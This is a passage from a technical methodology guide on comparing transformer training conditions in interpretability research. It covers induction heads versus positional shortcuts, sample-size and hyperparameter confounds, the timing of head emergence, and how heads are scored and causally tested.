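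The final heads can therefore depend on the order in which a model saw the data as well as on the data it saw last. Models at each setting in a graded series should be trained from newly initialised weights, with the same set of seeds at every setting. Training one model through the whole series, starting at the lowest setting, would save computing time but could give the wrong threshold. In the sorting task, a model that started with small gaps could keep its copy-suppression head well past the point where a new model would divide the vocabulary, and the researcher would put the threshold too high.

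## Tasks that can be solved by position or by content

A model can reach perfect accuracy on a task meant to produce an induction head by learning a positional shortcut instead. The shortcut can also reach the same training loss as induction, so researchers can't tell from loss or accuracy which solution the model learned. Two training conditions can therefore have the same loss and accuracy but produce different heads, and researchers can wrongly conclude that a task produced an induction head.

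### A task with two perfect solutions

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied how the training data decide between the two solutions. Each of their sequences contains ℓ filler tokens, a trigger, an output token, another ℓ filler tokens and the same trigger again. The model must then predict the output token. With ℓ = 3 and t as the trigger, a sequence might be

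f q m t h r d k t → h

An induction head finds the earlier t and copies the h after it. But a head can also find h by position alone, because the final trigger is at position T = 2ℓ + 3 and h is at position ℓ + 2, which equals (T + 1)/2. In this example, a head at position 9 only has to copy from position 5. This shortcut stays correct on the training data even if ℓ varies between sequences, as long as the two gaps within each sequence are equal. Varying ℓ can still change which solution the model learns.

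To see why, Kawata and colleagues analysed a model with one attention layer. One layer can't normally perform induction, so they put the identity of the previous token into the input at each position, which helps in a similar way to smeared keys. They started from zero weights and took one gradient step on the matrix that determines what the layer writes, then one on the matrix W that determines where it attends.

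Let p(i) stand for position i, e(w) for "the current token is w" and u(w) for "the previous token was w". With a single trigger w and a single gap length, and leaving out some cross terms, the result is

W ∝ (1/T) · [p(ℓ+2) + p(ℓ+3)] p(T)ᵀ + (1/T) · u(w) e(w)ᵀ

The positional term makes position T attend to positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3, whatever tokens are there. Position ℓ + 3 helps because its input also identifies the previous token, which is the output token. The content term makes a trigger attend to any position just after an earlier copy of that trigger. Both terms have the same strength.

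When ℓ varies, the positional term splits into a separate link for each value of ℓ. Sequences with ℓ = 3 strengthen the link from position 9 to position 5, those with ℓ = 4 the link from 11 to 6, and those with ℓ = 8 the link from 19 to 10. The content term doesn't split, because every sequence with trigger w strengthens the same link between w and the position after it.

### The max-sum ratio

If q(ℓ) is the probability of gap length ℓ, Kawata and colleagues define the max-sum ratio as

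R = [largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ] / [sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all ℓ]

The numerator represents the strongest positional link and the denominator represents the content link. Dividing by ℓ accounts for the factor 1/T in the formula for W, since T is roughly proportional to ℓ.

With a single gap length, the largest value is also the sum, so R = 1. If lengths 3 to 8 are equally common, the probabilities cancel and

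R = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) = 0.333 / 1.218 ≈ 0.27

The number of possible triggers also matters. Sequences with different triggers strengthen different content links, so with N equally common triggers, each content link gets 1/N of the signal. Positional links don't depend on the trigger, so they keep their full strength. The strongest positional link is therefore about N × R times as strong as each content link.

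Kawata and colleagues plotted W for a model with two triggers. For gap 3, N × R is 2, and the link from position 9 to position 5 was much stronger than the content links, which were also present. For gaps 3 to 8, N × R is about 0.55, and the content links were stronger than any positional link.

Their main theorem, which assumes unlimited training data, gives two cut-offs, ε₁ and ε₂:

- If R < ε₁, the model predicts the right output for every pair of gaps that fits in the context, equal or not.
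- If R > ε₂, the model fails on some sequences with unequal gaps.
- Both cut-offs are Θ(1/N), meaning that each stays within constant multiples of one over the number of triggers.

The theorem doesn't give the constants, so a researcher can't use it to decide whether 0.27 is low enough for two triggers, but it does show that doubling the number of triggers roughly halves the required ratio. Someone who adds triggers to get a more general induction head, as in the comparison of fixed and random triggers, may also need more varied gaps.

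Adding gap lengths lowers R very slowly if the shortest gaps stay common. If all gap lengths from the shortest to the longest are equally common, bringing R down to 0.1 requires a longest gap of 12,367 when the shortest is 1, but only 26 when the shortest is 10. Making longer gaps more common, with q(ℓ) proportional to ℓ, can also lower R. Every q(ℓ)/ℓ is then the same, so R is one over the number of lengths. For gaps 3 to 8, this lowers R from 0.27 to 0.17 without adding lengths.

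Both methods lengthen the sequences, so a comparison has to account for length. Even with equal probabilities, replacing a fixed gap of 3 with gaps from 3 to 8 raises the average input from 9 tokens to 14. Separate conditions with a fixed gap of 5 and a fixed gap of 8 would help, because their sequences are longer but R is still 1.

### Tests with unequal gaps

To find out which solution a model had learned, Kawata and colleagues moved the earlier trigger and its output without changing the sequence's length. For example, a test sequence could be

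f t h q m r d k t

An induction head still predicts h, but a head that copies from position 5 predicts m. The one-layer model was trained on many ranges of gap length between 3 and 15, with 8,192 sequences for each range, and tested on 1,024 sequences with unequal gaps. For a given shortest gap, accuracy tended to rise as the longest gap increased. With more triggers, the model needed a wider range of gaps to reach high accuracy, as the theorem predicts.

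The wrong answers are also informative. The theory predicts two characteristic errors:

- The model copies the token at the midpoint, (T + 1)/2, where the output would be if the gaps were equal.
- The model copies the token at the position that held the output in the shortest training sequences, whatever the length of the current one. The shortest gap usually has the strongest positional link.

Kawata and colleagues found both errors. Midpoint errors were more common when the range of gaps was narrow, and both kinds became rarer as the longest gap increased. The measured rates may overstate the errors because they include cases in which the wrong position happened to hold the right token. They are still more informative than accuracy, because a model that keeps copying the midpoint has learned the shortcut, while one whose errors follow no pattern may have learned neither solution.

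The same trend appeared in a more realistic model, with three layers, one head per layer and MLPs. Kawata and colleagues trained all of its weights together with AdamW and did not supply the previous token. Wider ranges of gaps again gave higher accuracy on unequal gaps and fewer positional errors, but the transition was less sharp. They stopped training once accuracy on sequences with equal gaps passed 90%, so all the models did well on the kind of data they had trained on, and their differences appeared only on unequal gaps. Because training stopped there, it is also unclear whether longer training would have replaced the shortcut with induction.

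The one-layer theory covers only part of how an induction head forms. Its input already contains the previous token, so it doesn't describe how a model learns a previous-token head or whether a delay in learning one would favour the shortcut. It also assumes absolute positions, with a separate vector for each position.

### Absolute positions and distances

Many transformers encode the distance between two tokens instead. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), for example, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the attention score depends on how far apart they are. In such a model, the shortcut for a single gap of 3 would be to copy from four places back. Kawata and colleagues leave to future work which shortcuts arise with relative positions.

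A model that relies only on position can still succeed on sequences longer than those it trained on, so the common test of trying longer sequences doesn't reliably detect a positional shortcut. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) describes two-layer transformers trained to copy the token three places back, a purely positional task, on sequences of up to 16 tokens. At 48 tokens, the model with RoPE still had perfect accuracy, while accuracy with learned absolute positions had fallen to 37%.

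Other positional solutions do fail on longer sequences, even with RoPE. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained the same 12-layer transformer, with one head per layer, on two tasks that both require following a chain of up to four steps back through the sequence. In the number task, each number gives the distance to jump, and in the letter task, each pair of letters gives the letter to look for next. The number task produced both positional and content-based heads, while the letter task produced only content-based ones.

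Urrutia and colleagues then added irrelevant tokens to make the sequences longer. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to 850 tokens, 53 times the original length, but the model for the number task could barely handle longer sequences. It did much worse than the model that copied from three places back, probably because its heads had to distinguish many distances instead of learning one. How well a model handles longer sequences therefore depends on the kind of positional solution it learns, as well as on whether its solution is positional.

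### Sample size can look like a task effect

The number of training sequences can also determine which solution is better. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, analysed a single attention layer simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input consisted of two tokens, represented by random vectors of dimension d. The layer had to reproduce the output of a target that mixed the two tokens using

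target attention = (1 − ω) · (attention based on content) + ω · (fixed attention based on position)

With ω = 0.3, for example, 30% of the target's attention depended only on position. Cui and colleagues found two solutions, one in which the layer attended largely by content, which they call semantic, and one in which it relied partly on position. Which of them had the lower training loss depended on

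α = n / d

where n is the number of training samples. For a sizeable range of ω, the positional solution had the lower loss when α was below a threshold, and the content solution had the lower loss above it. The threshold rose with ω, because a more positional target contains less evidence about content.

The task is the same on both sides of the threshold. If a researcher trains a model on 500 sequences from one task and another on 50,000 from a second task, and finds a content-based head only in the second model, the larger sample might fully explain the difference. Both tasks need the same number of distinct sequences, and repeating the comparison at several sample sizes would show whether the difference between tasks persists.

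Equal sample sizes may not be enough when one condition has more varied data. With a fixed number of sequences, adding gap lengths leaves fewer examples of each. In the limited-data version of Kawata and colleagues' theorem, the number of sequences that is enough to guarantee the result for the attention matrix grows in proportion to the number of equally common gap lengths. A condition with varied gaps could therefore fail to produce an induction head because it has too little data, even though its max-sum ratio is low.

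Cui and colleagues' result describes which solution has the lower loss, but training doesn't always find that solution. In their main experiments, they started gradient descent near one solution or the other, and reaching the content solution this way required knowing the target's weights. When they trained from random weights with the Adam optimiser, some runs reached the positional solution, some the content solution and some neither. In larger models, the content solution was less common than the positional one. The theory is good evidence that sample size can change which solution is better, but it covers only a very simple layer, so it can't predict the threshold for an ordinary transformer.

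They also compared the attention layer with a linear model that used only positions. In the setting they plotted, the attention layer did worse than the linear model while relying on position, and did better only once it had learned the content solution and had enough data. Such a positional baseline takes little compute to train. If it matches the transformer's loss, that loss is not evidence that the transformer uses content.

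Sometimes both solutions are almost perfect. In a separate experiment, Cui and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to count how often each token occurred in a 15-token sequence. They held some weights at zero to push the model towards one solution or the other. In one model, attention hardly depended on the tokens and the MLP did the counting, while in the other, identical tokens attended to each other. Both reached nearly 100% accuracy on test data, and both kept their solution when training continued with all weights free to change. Testing on held-out sequences from the training distribution can't distinguish such models any better than testing on the training data can.

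### Similar losses on repeated blocks

An informal experiment with repeated letters shows that two models with similar losses can behave very differently. Each training sequence was a random six-letter block repeated four times, such as ABCDEFABCDEFABCDEFABCDEF. The experimenter trained three small attention-only models with four heads per layer: an ordinary one-layer model, a one-layer model with smeared keys, and an ordinary two-layer model.

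On test sequences of the same kind, the loss was 1.24 for the model with smeared keys and 1.40 for the two-layer model. If these averages cover all 23 predictions in a sequence, the lowest possible loss is about 0.71, so neither model had fully solved the task. From the weights and attention patterns, the experimenter inferred these algorithms:

- The ordinary one-layer model copies from roughly the last ten letters, favouring recent ones, and avoids repeating the current letter.
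- The one-layer model with smeared keys copies the letter five places before the current one and avoids roughly the last three letters.
- The two-layer model avoids roughly the last four to six letters and copies the first occurrence of the letter that should come next. The experimenter was less confident about this account.

The fixed block length made induction unnecessary, even for the model with smeared keys. In every block after the first, a model can predict the next letter by copying the letter six places before it, which is five places before the current one.

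To tell the models apart, the experimenter used sequences that began with two different blocks, XYZRSTABCDEF, and measured the loss on two possible continuations. The table also shows how many of the 12 letters each of three simple strategies would get right, assuming no letter occurs in both blocks.

| Strategy or model | Continuation XYZRSTXYZRST | Continuation ABCDEFABCDEF |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from six places before the next letter | 6 of 12 correct | 12 of 12 correct |
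| Copy from the same place in the first block | 12 of 12 correct | 0 of 12 correct |
| Induction, using the latest match | 10 of 12 correct | 11 of 12 correct |
| One-layer model with smeared keys | Loss 0.99 | Loss 0.73 |
| Two-layer model | Loss 0.73 | Loss 6.42 |

The one-layer model did slightly better on the second continuation, as expected from its algorithm. The two-layer model's loss was almost nine times as high on the second continuation as on the first. An ordinary induction head would do well on both, because each A in the second continuation has an earlier A followed by B. The two-layer model's losses look much more like the result of copying from the first block by position.

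This is surprising, because the experimenter had found signs that the second layer's keys used the output of a first-layer head, as they do in an induction circuit. That connection is evidently not enough to show that a model finds the answer by content. The experimenter compared only one model of each type, so another seed might have given a different result. The models also differed in architecture rather than training data, but the same kind of difference could go unnoticed between models trained on different data.

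Some unusual sequences don't distinguish the two models. Both had a loss of 2.31 on sequences with doubled letters, such as those beginning AABBCC, apparently because both had learned to avoid repeating the current letter.

### Building sequences that separate the solutions

We can test whether the model uses position or content by evaluating it on sequences where the two give different answers. The table gives examples of these sequences for a model trained on the trigger task with a single gap of 3.

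| Test sequence | Copy from position 5 | Copy from four places back | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| f q m t h r d k t | h | h | h |
| f t h q m r d k t | m | m | h |
| a b f q m t h r d k t | m | h | h |
| f t h q m r d k a b t | m | d | h |

The top row is an ordinary training sequence, on which all three solutions give the same answer. In the next row the trigger has moved, and induction gives a different answer from both shortcuts. Adding two letters at the start makes the shortcut based on absolute position fail, but the one based on distance still works, so a positional model can pass a length test. The last row is the only one where all three solutions give different answers.

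If the model learns a separate vector for each position, the vector for position 11 is untrained, and the model could fail on the longer sequences for that reason alone. Kawata and colleagues avoided this problem by moving the trigger within sequence lengths that the model had already seen. Where longer sequences are necessary, the errors help identify the cause. A model that consistently predicts m is copying from position 5, while a model with an untrained position vector is more likely to make scattered errors.

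Recording the probability of each candidate answer, not just the top prediction, also helps. In the model trained on gap 3, W contained a content term that was weaker than the positional one. A model like that can fail every test with unequal gaps and still have part of an induction mechanism. Researchers could use the difference between the logits for h and m to measure how strongly one solution outweighs the other and compare it across conditions.

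Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) describe a related test for individual heads in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. They swap blocks of tokens and compare the attention before and after. If the attention stays in the same places, the head is positional, and if it moves with the tokens, the head is symbolic, meaning it responds to content. They proved that a head can fit both descriptions only if its attention is nearly uniform, so high scores on both usually mean that the head isn't focusing on anything.

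In the trigger task, the swap should move the trigger and its output together, because separating them would destroy the pattern that an induction head depends on. The test should also focus on the head that copies the answer, because a previous-token head is positional even when it is part of an induction circuit. Finding a positional head somewhere in the model therefore doesn't show that the model uses a shortcut.

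Like training accuracy, the prefix-matching score can fail to distinguish a head that matches content from one that uses only position. On a random string of 20 symbols shown twice, the token that followed the current one the first time is always 19 places back. A head that always attends 19 places back gets a perfect score without matching any content. If all the training strings had 20 symbols, the researcher should measure the score on strings of several other lengths and put a different number of random symbols between the two copies in each test sequence.

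## Holding the model and its training fixed

A model's positional encoding, as well as its training data, can affect whether it finds answers by position or by content. A comparison of training data therefore needs the same architecture and training recipe in every condition. But researchers may not think to record some architectural settings, and a shared recipe can still suit one data set much better than another. Two models can also look different only because one takes longer to form the same head.

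### What the same architecture covers

| Setting | How it can change the heads |
|---|---|
| Depth | A one-layer model has no earlier head to supply the keys that induction needs |
| Width and embedding size | Very narrow embeddings can make a head hard to learn, as in the counting task |
| Number and size of heads | Extra heads can duplicate each other, and very small heads lose part of what they copy |
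| Positional encoding | It determines which positional shortcuts the model can learn |
| Normalisation | Removing it can make a task harder to learn |
| Feed-forward (MLP) layers | They allow other circuits, such as the memorising circuit in the Markov task |

Every condition should share all of these settings, even if one of the tasks doesn't need them. List sorting needs one layer and item-label recall needs two, so a comparison of the heads they produce should use two layers for both.

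Some settings depend on each other because most transformers divide their width equally among the heads, so doubling the number of heads halves the size of each one. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance–Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers*, studied this trade-off on a task where the model outputs the sum of the four previous token vectors. For eight-dimensional tokens and a width of 256, they predicted from theory that 32 heads with eight dimensions each would work best, and their experiments supported this. They advise against using very many heads, because heads that are too small can hurt performance even on simple tasks.

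### Too few layers and too many heads

A model with too few layers can hide an effect of the data, as an ordinary one-layer model would in the opening contrast. Before running the full contrast, it is worth checking that the architecture can form the head under at least one condition.

Having more heads than the task needs can also be a problem, because several heads can learn to do the same job. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* describes a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads in its second layer. The task was to recall the label of one of two items, and all eight heads came to favour the correct label to some extent. Accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 98% when only the strongest of these heads was active, and also when only the other seven were. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each alone was enough for at least one of the strongest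 induction heads to perform better than chance.

The model could also learn the task with fewer than eight heads. When the experimenters allowed only one second-layer head to work throughout training, the model still solved the task, whichever head they chose, but it learned more slowly. The number of induction heads in a trained model therefore depends partly on how many heads were available, so a task that produces six induction heads doesn't necessarily require more of them than a task that produces three.

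Extra heads can also specialise. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) reports two induction heads in a two-layer model trained on text and code. Ablating one most damaged predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, while the other mattered more for other kinds of repetition. A model with room for only one induction head could not have divided the work this way. Running the comparison with fewer and with more heads would show whether a difference between conditions depends on having extra heads.

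### One task, two algorithms

The best-known example of architecture changing what a model learns comes from modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add pairs of numbers modulo 59. Models with different architectures learned different algorithms from the same data.

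In both algorithms, the model represents each number as a point on a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two points, which requires multiplying their coordinates. The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between them and works out the answer from the direction of that midpoint. If a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle, the logits are

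Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula makes the model less confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. On a circle of 12 numbers, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The model compensates by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza model, its accuracy was 32.8%, but with three circles it was 91.4%.

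The formulas also provide a test, because the correct answer's logit should depend on a − b in a Pizza model but not in a Clock model. A standard one-layer transformer behaved like a Clock, while a model that gave every position constant attention behaved like a Pizza. In the constant-attention model, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from each main circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

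Zhong and colleagues then mixed ordinary and constant attention in different proportions. One-layer models switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention increased, and wider models needed a larger share to switch. For some mixtures, changing only the width was enough to change the algorithm. All the models in this comparison had perfect validation accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have shown which algorithm a model used.

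Many models used neither algorithm. Only about 34% of the successful one-layer models arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of models with two to four layers. The others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), disputes how different the two algorithms are. It re-examined one of the original Pizza models and compared it with a Clock model. In both, groups of neurons responded to numbers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and each model found the answer by combining several groups with different intervals. The paper interprets this as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others.

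The two accounts are compatible because they describe the models at different levels. Two models can share an abstract algorithm and still use attention differently. Comparing attention heads concerns how the models use attention, so it should be clear whether a prediction is about the heads or the overall algorithm.

### Shared or tuned hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings that the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. If every condition uses the same values, only the data differ. However, a learning rate that works well for one data set may be too low for another. Suppose task A produces an induction head at a learning rate of 0.0003 and task B does not, but both produce one at 0.001. An experiment run only at 0.0003 would make it look as though task B doesn't produce induction heads.

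Tuning the training settings separately for each task gives the model a better chance of learning each one well. This makes sense if the question is which heads a well-trained model uses for each task. But the settings then vary along with the task, and they can affect the heads directly. In list sorting, for example, weight decay is the proposed reason that a surplus head shrinks away.

We can see the problem by writing m(D, o) for the head measurement after training on data D with recipe o. If o₀ is the best recipe for D₀ and o₁ is the best for D₁, the difference between the tuned models is

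m(D₁, o₁) − m(D₀, o₀) = [m(D₁, o₁) − m(D₀, o₁)] + [m(D₀, o₁) − m(D₀, o₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the data under recipe o₁. The second is the effect of changing the recipe while the data stay the same. We can separate these effects by training on both data sets with both recipes, but not by comparing only the two tuned models.

A broader solution is to repeat the comparison over several settings, such as three learning rates and two weight decay strengths, and report the difference at each. If the difference appears wherever both models train successfully, the choice of settings is unlikely to explain it. If it appears at only one learning rate, the data may have changed how easily the model trains rather than which heads it eventually forms. Any tuning should give each condition the same number of trials and select settings by loss. Selecting them by induction score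 would favour the result the researcher is looking for.

The choice of which runs to report also matters. In the task of summing four tokens, Yu and colleagues tried several learning rates and seeds and reported the best result. That suits their question of how small an error each architecture could reach. A comparison of training tasks is meant to show what training usually produces, so it should include the ordinary runs and the failures as well.

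*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that the model and training recipe can change how much a property of the data affects learning. It uses a regression task in which the answer depends on only one vector in the sequence, so the model has to learn where to attend. The loss stays almost flat at first and then drops suddenly. In a simplified attention model trained by plain gradient descent, the flat period grew roughly with the square root of the vectors' dimension d. In a two-layer transformer trained with the Adam optimiser, it grew with d^1.29. Quadrupling d would therefore make the flat period about twice as long in the first case and six times as long in the second.

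Those two experiments differed in several ways, including the exact task, so the optimiser alone may not explain the change. But when Zucchet and colleagues replaced Adam with ordinary stochastic gradient descent in the transformer, learning became much slower and depended more strongly on the difficulty of the task. Changing the optimiser could therefore make two data sets that seemed similar look very different.

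### When induction heads emerge

Batch size and context length are easy to overlook because they can seem like practical details. Aoyama and colleagues found that they largely determine when induction heads emerge in language models trained on natural text. Their formula for the number of updates is

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in each batch and C is the context length in tokens. They fitted it to 35 models with between 50 million and about 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Emergence here means the point at which the highest prefix-matching score in the model begins its steep rise.

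Suppose two conditions both use a batch size of 16, but one has a context length of 64 and the other 1,024. The formula gives these results.

| | Context length 64 | Context length 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates before emergence | About 15,600 | About 2,800 |
| Tokens before emergence | About 16 million | About 46 million |
| Heads expected after 5,000 updates? | No | Yes |
| Heads expected after 30 million tokens? | Yes | No |

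Both models eventually form induction heads, but a researcher who compares them too early would conclude that only one data set produces these heads. After 5,000 updates, that would seem to be the second data set, and after 30 million tokens, the first.

The formula gives only approximate times. For the two settings in the table, the averages over three seeds correspond to about 20,300 and 3,200 updates, which are later than predicted but still far apart.

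Part of the gap may come from the learning-rate schedule. Aoyama and colleagues trained each model on one billion tokens and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1% of steps. With a batch size of 16, this warm-up lasts about 9,800 updates at a context length of 64 and 610 at a length of 1,024. Subtracting the whole warm-up from the predicted times still leaves about 5,800 and 2,200 updates, so the schedule probably doesn't explain the entire gap. These models also shared one peak learning rate, which the formula doesn't include.

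Context length had the opposite effect when Zucchet and colleagues trained models on a version of item-label recall. The time needed to reach 5% accuracy was proportional to

V^0.79 × P^2.25

where V is the vocabulary size and P is the number of pairs. Increasing the number of pairs from 8 to 32 would make learning take about 23 times as long. In the formula for natural text, making the context four times as long would instead reduce the number of updates by a factor of about 2.4.

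The two results probably differ because a longer context has different effects in the two settings. In natural text, it gives the model more predictions to learn from in each update and more repeated pairs of tokens. In the recall task, only the final answer counts towards the loss, so a longer sequence mainly adds more pairs to search through. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that this difficulty may also delay induction heads in natural text once the context is long enough, and they saw some signs of this at the longest lengths. The formula is therefore a reason to be careful about timing, but it can't be used to decide how long to train on a synthetic task.

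### Choosing when to compare the models

There are several reasonable times to compare two models, and each answers a different question.

| Point of comparison | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Equal updates | Which model forms the head in fewer training steps | A longer context or larger batch supplies more tokens in each step |
| Equal tokens | Which model forms the head after seeing less data | A model with larger batches has had fewer updates |
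| Equal progress towards the lowest possible loss | Whether models that have learned equally well use the same heads | The loss may fall that far only after the head has formed |
| A plateau in the loss | Which heads remain once learning appears to have stopped | The plateau may be temporary |

If every condition uses the same batch size, sequence length and loss mask, then conditions with the same number of updates also have the same number of tokens and of predictions counted in the loss. The first two rows then give the same comparison, which is a good reason to match these settings.

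The learning rate schedule can still make the comparison unequal. Many schedules lower the learning rate gradually until a planned final step, so a model halfway through a long run is not equivalent to one that has finished a run half as long. Both runs should be planned for the same number of steps, even if the researcher later compares earlier checkpoints.

To compare models at equal progress, we need the loss at the start, L₀, and the loss floor for the data set, L*. If the current loss is L, then

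progress = (L₀ − L) / (L₀ − L*)

In the opening contrast, with 50 symbols and strings of 20, a model that begins with uniform predictions starts at an average loss of 3.91 nats. The lowest possible average loss on repeated strings is 1.96, so a model that reaches 2.15 has made about 90% of the possible progress. Its average loss on the second half must be about 0.4 nats, which requires some form of copying. Choosing this checkpoint therefore almost guarantees that the model has a copying mechanism, but doesn't determine whether it uses position or content.

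The fully random condition can't be matched on equal progress. Its loss starts at the lowest possible value, so the numerator and denominator of the progress fraction are both zero. The random model should instead train for as many updates as the model with repeated strings.

Stopping training when the loss plateaus can also be misleading. In the two-item task from *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, the loss levelled off at ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the model was guessing between the two labels in the sequence. Induction heads formed only after this plateau. A researcher can detect the problem by comparing the plateau with the lowest possible loss, which is zero here because the sequence always contains the answer.

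The data can change how long a plateau lasts. In the same study, more item classes delayed induction heads by slowing the matching step, and more labels delayed them by slowing the copying step. Models trained with different numbers of labels could therefore form the same circuit at different times.

The safest approach is to save checkpoints throughout training and plot the head scores against updates, tokens and progress. Checkpoints should be closer together near the beginning, when the heads often form. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints from each one-billion-token run, more than half of them in the first 100 million tokens. They needed more than one checkpoint to find that raising the share of passages with repeated pairs made the prefix-matching score rise faster but had no significant effect on when the rise began.

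### Heads that fade or change

Training longer doesn't guarantee a more accurate comparison, because a model can form a circuit and later lose it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* cites a 2023 finding by Singh and colleagues that in-context learning can disappear if training continues long enough, and suggests that this can happen when a task allows several competing solutions. The Markov experiments of Gibson and colleagues fit this explanation, because a memorising circuit could replace an earlier induction head.

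Training on a data set can therefore produce an induction head that disappears before training ends. If the model in condition A forms a head at 10,000 updates and loses it at 80,000, while the model in condition B forms one at 60,000 and keeps it, the comparison depends on which checkpoint the researcher examines. Only A has the head at 20,000 updates, both have it at 70,000, and only B has it at 100,000. The researcher should report when each head appeared, how strong it became and whether it lasted, instead of comparing the models at a single checkpoint.

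Individual heads can change their roles too. Wang and colleagues followed a two-layer attention-only model through training. The model first learned which tokens commonly follow one another, then learned longer patterns that could include gaps, and later developed previous-token and induction heads. Some heads that helped predict simple patterns after 8,500 steps had become previous-token or induction heads by the end. A head's role at an early checkpoint therefore doesn't show which role it will have later.

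A model that has learned a shortcut by the middle of training may still learn a more general solution later. In the recall task, Zucchet and colleagues repeated the queried token within training sequences and tested the models on sequences without repetition. Repetition made learning up to four times as fast, but too much of it led models to learn strategies that failed on the test, such as choosing the most frequent value. With large amounts of repetition, test accuracy began to rise only late in training, which they suggest was because a few training sequences still contained no repetition.

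### The order of the training data

A curriculum is a planned order of training examples, usually from easy to difficult. If a researcher uses one for only some conditions, the conditions also differ in training order. The list-sorting experiments showed that earlier training can have a lasting effect on the heads.

A curriculum can also arise by accident. If a program writes all the short sequences to a file before the long ones, and the training code reads the file in order, the model learns from the short sequences first. Two files with the same sequences in a different order could produce different heads, and a table of token frequencies and sequence lengths would not show why.

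Zucchet and colleagues found that showing some examples more often can speed up learning at first, but that more varied data is better in the long run. A model might therefore form a head sooner if the repeated examples come at the beginning of its training data than if they are spread evenly, although Zucchet and colleagues did not test this directly.

For most comparisons, it is enough to draw every batch at random from all of a condition's data. If a task can't be learned without a curriculum, every condition should change difficulty at the same updates, and the researcher should train another model on the same sequences in random order. If the model trained in random order forms the same heads, the curriculum's order didn't produce them. If it fails to learn the task, the heads depend on the curriculum as well as the data.

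## Scoring heads and testing that they do the work

After training, the researcher has several models per condition, but their attention heads are unlabeled. A score measures how closely a head's attention follows a known pattern, such as attending to the previous token. A causal test measures how disabling the head affects the model's predictions. Comparing training conditions requires both, because some heads score high but have almost no effect on the predictions.

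### Scores for three attention patterns

The standard probe is a string of n random tokens shown twice, which fills positions 1 to 2n. If no token repeats within the string, each token in the second copy matches exactly one earlier token. Let a(i, j) be a head's attention from position i to position j.

| Score | Formula | Score for uniform attention, n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Average of a(i, i − 1) for i = 2 to 2n | 0.042 |
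| Duplicate-token | Average of a(i, i − n) for i = n + 1 to 2n | 0.014 |
| Prefix-matching | Average of a(i, i − n + 1) for i = n + 1 to 2n | 0.014 |

A head that always attends to the right position scores 1. A head that attends equally to every available position gives each one 1/i, so its prefix-matching score on a 50-token string is

(1/50) × (1/51 + 1/52 + … + 1/100) ≈ 0.0138

For a string of n tokens, this baseline is roughly 0.69/n. Aoyama and colleagues used 50 tokens but shortened the string for models with short contexts. A context of eight tokens can hold two copies of a string of at most four tokens, for which uniform attention scores 0.16. Researchers comparing two conditions should therefore use the same string length or compare each score with its own baseline.

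### Direct logit attribution

Attention scores cover only the QK circuit. Direct logit attribution measures what a head writes by passing its output straight through the model's final matrix, W_U. If oᵢ is the head's output at position i and t is the correct next token, then

attribution(i) = (W_U oᵢ)ₜ − average over all tokens v of (W_U oᵢ)ᵥ

Olsson and colleagues subtract the average because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The result, averaged over the second copy of the string, is positive for an induction head and negative for a copy-suppression head.

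Copying scores can lose the sign of a head's effect. The measure that Olsson and colleagues used sets negative effects to zero, and the version that Aoyama and colleagues used also counts only positive contributions. Both give a head that suppresses the right token the same score as a head that has no effect. A comparison of training tasks should keep the negative values, especially if one data set may discourage copying, as the altered loss mask of Şahin and colleagues did.

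This method also misses what a head contributes through later layers. A previous-token head can have an attribution near zero even though the induction head depends on it, so the researcher has to test it by ablation.

A third measurement is how well the whole model predicts the second copy. Accuracy alone is crude because it counts only the top prediction. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the correct token could rise from last place to second without changing accuracy. In one model that Aoyama and colleagues followed through training, accuracy rose slightly after the head scores and the correct token's average rank improved. Recording the loss or the rank avoids this delay.

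### Thresholds and noise

Even in an untrained model, the strongest head will score slightly above the uniform value by chance. The researcher can measure this baseline by running the probe on each model before its first training step. Conditions with the same seed start from the same untrained model, so they have the same baseline.

Trained heads need another check because they may concentrate their attention on certain positions for unrelated reasons. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) measured how much attention the heads in language models gave to a randomly chosen position, repeating this 500 times per model. Xu used the 99th percentile of these values as a noise floor for the induction scores.

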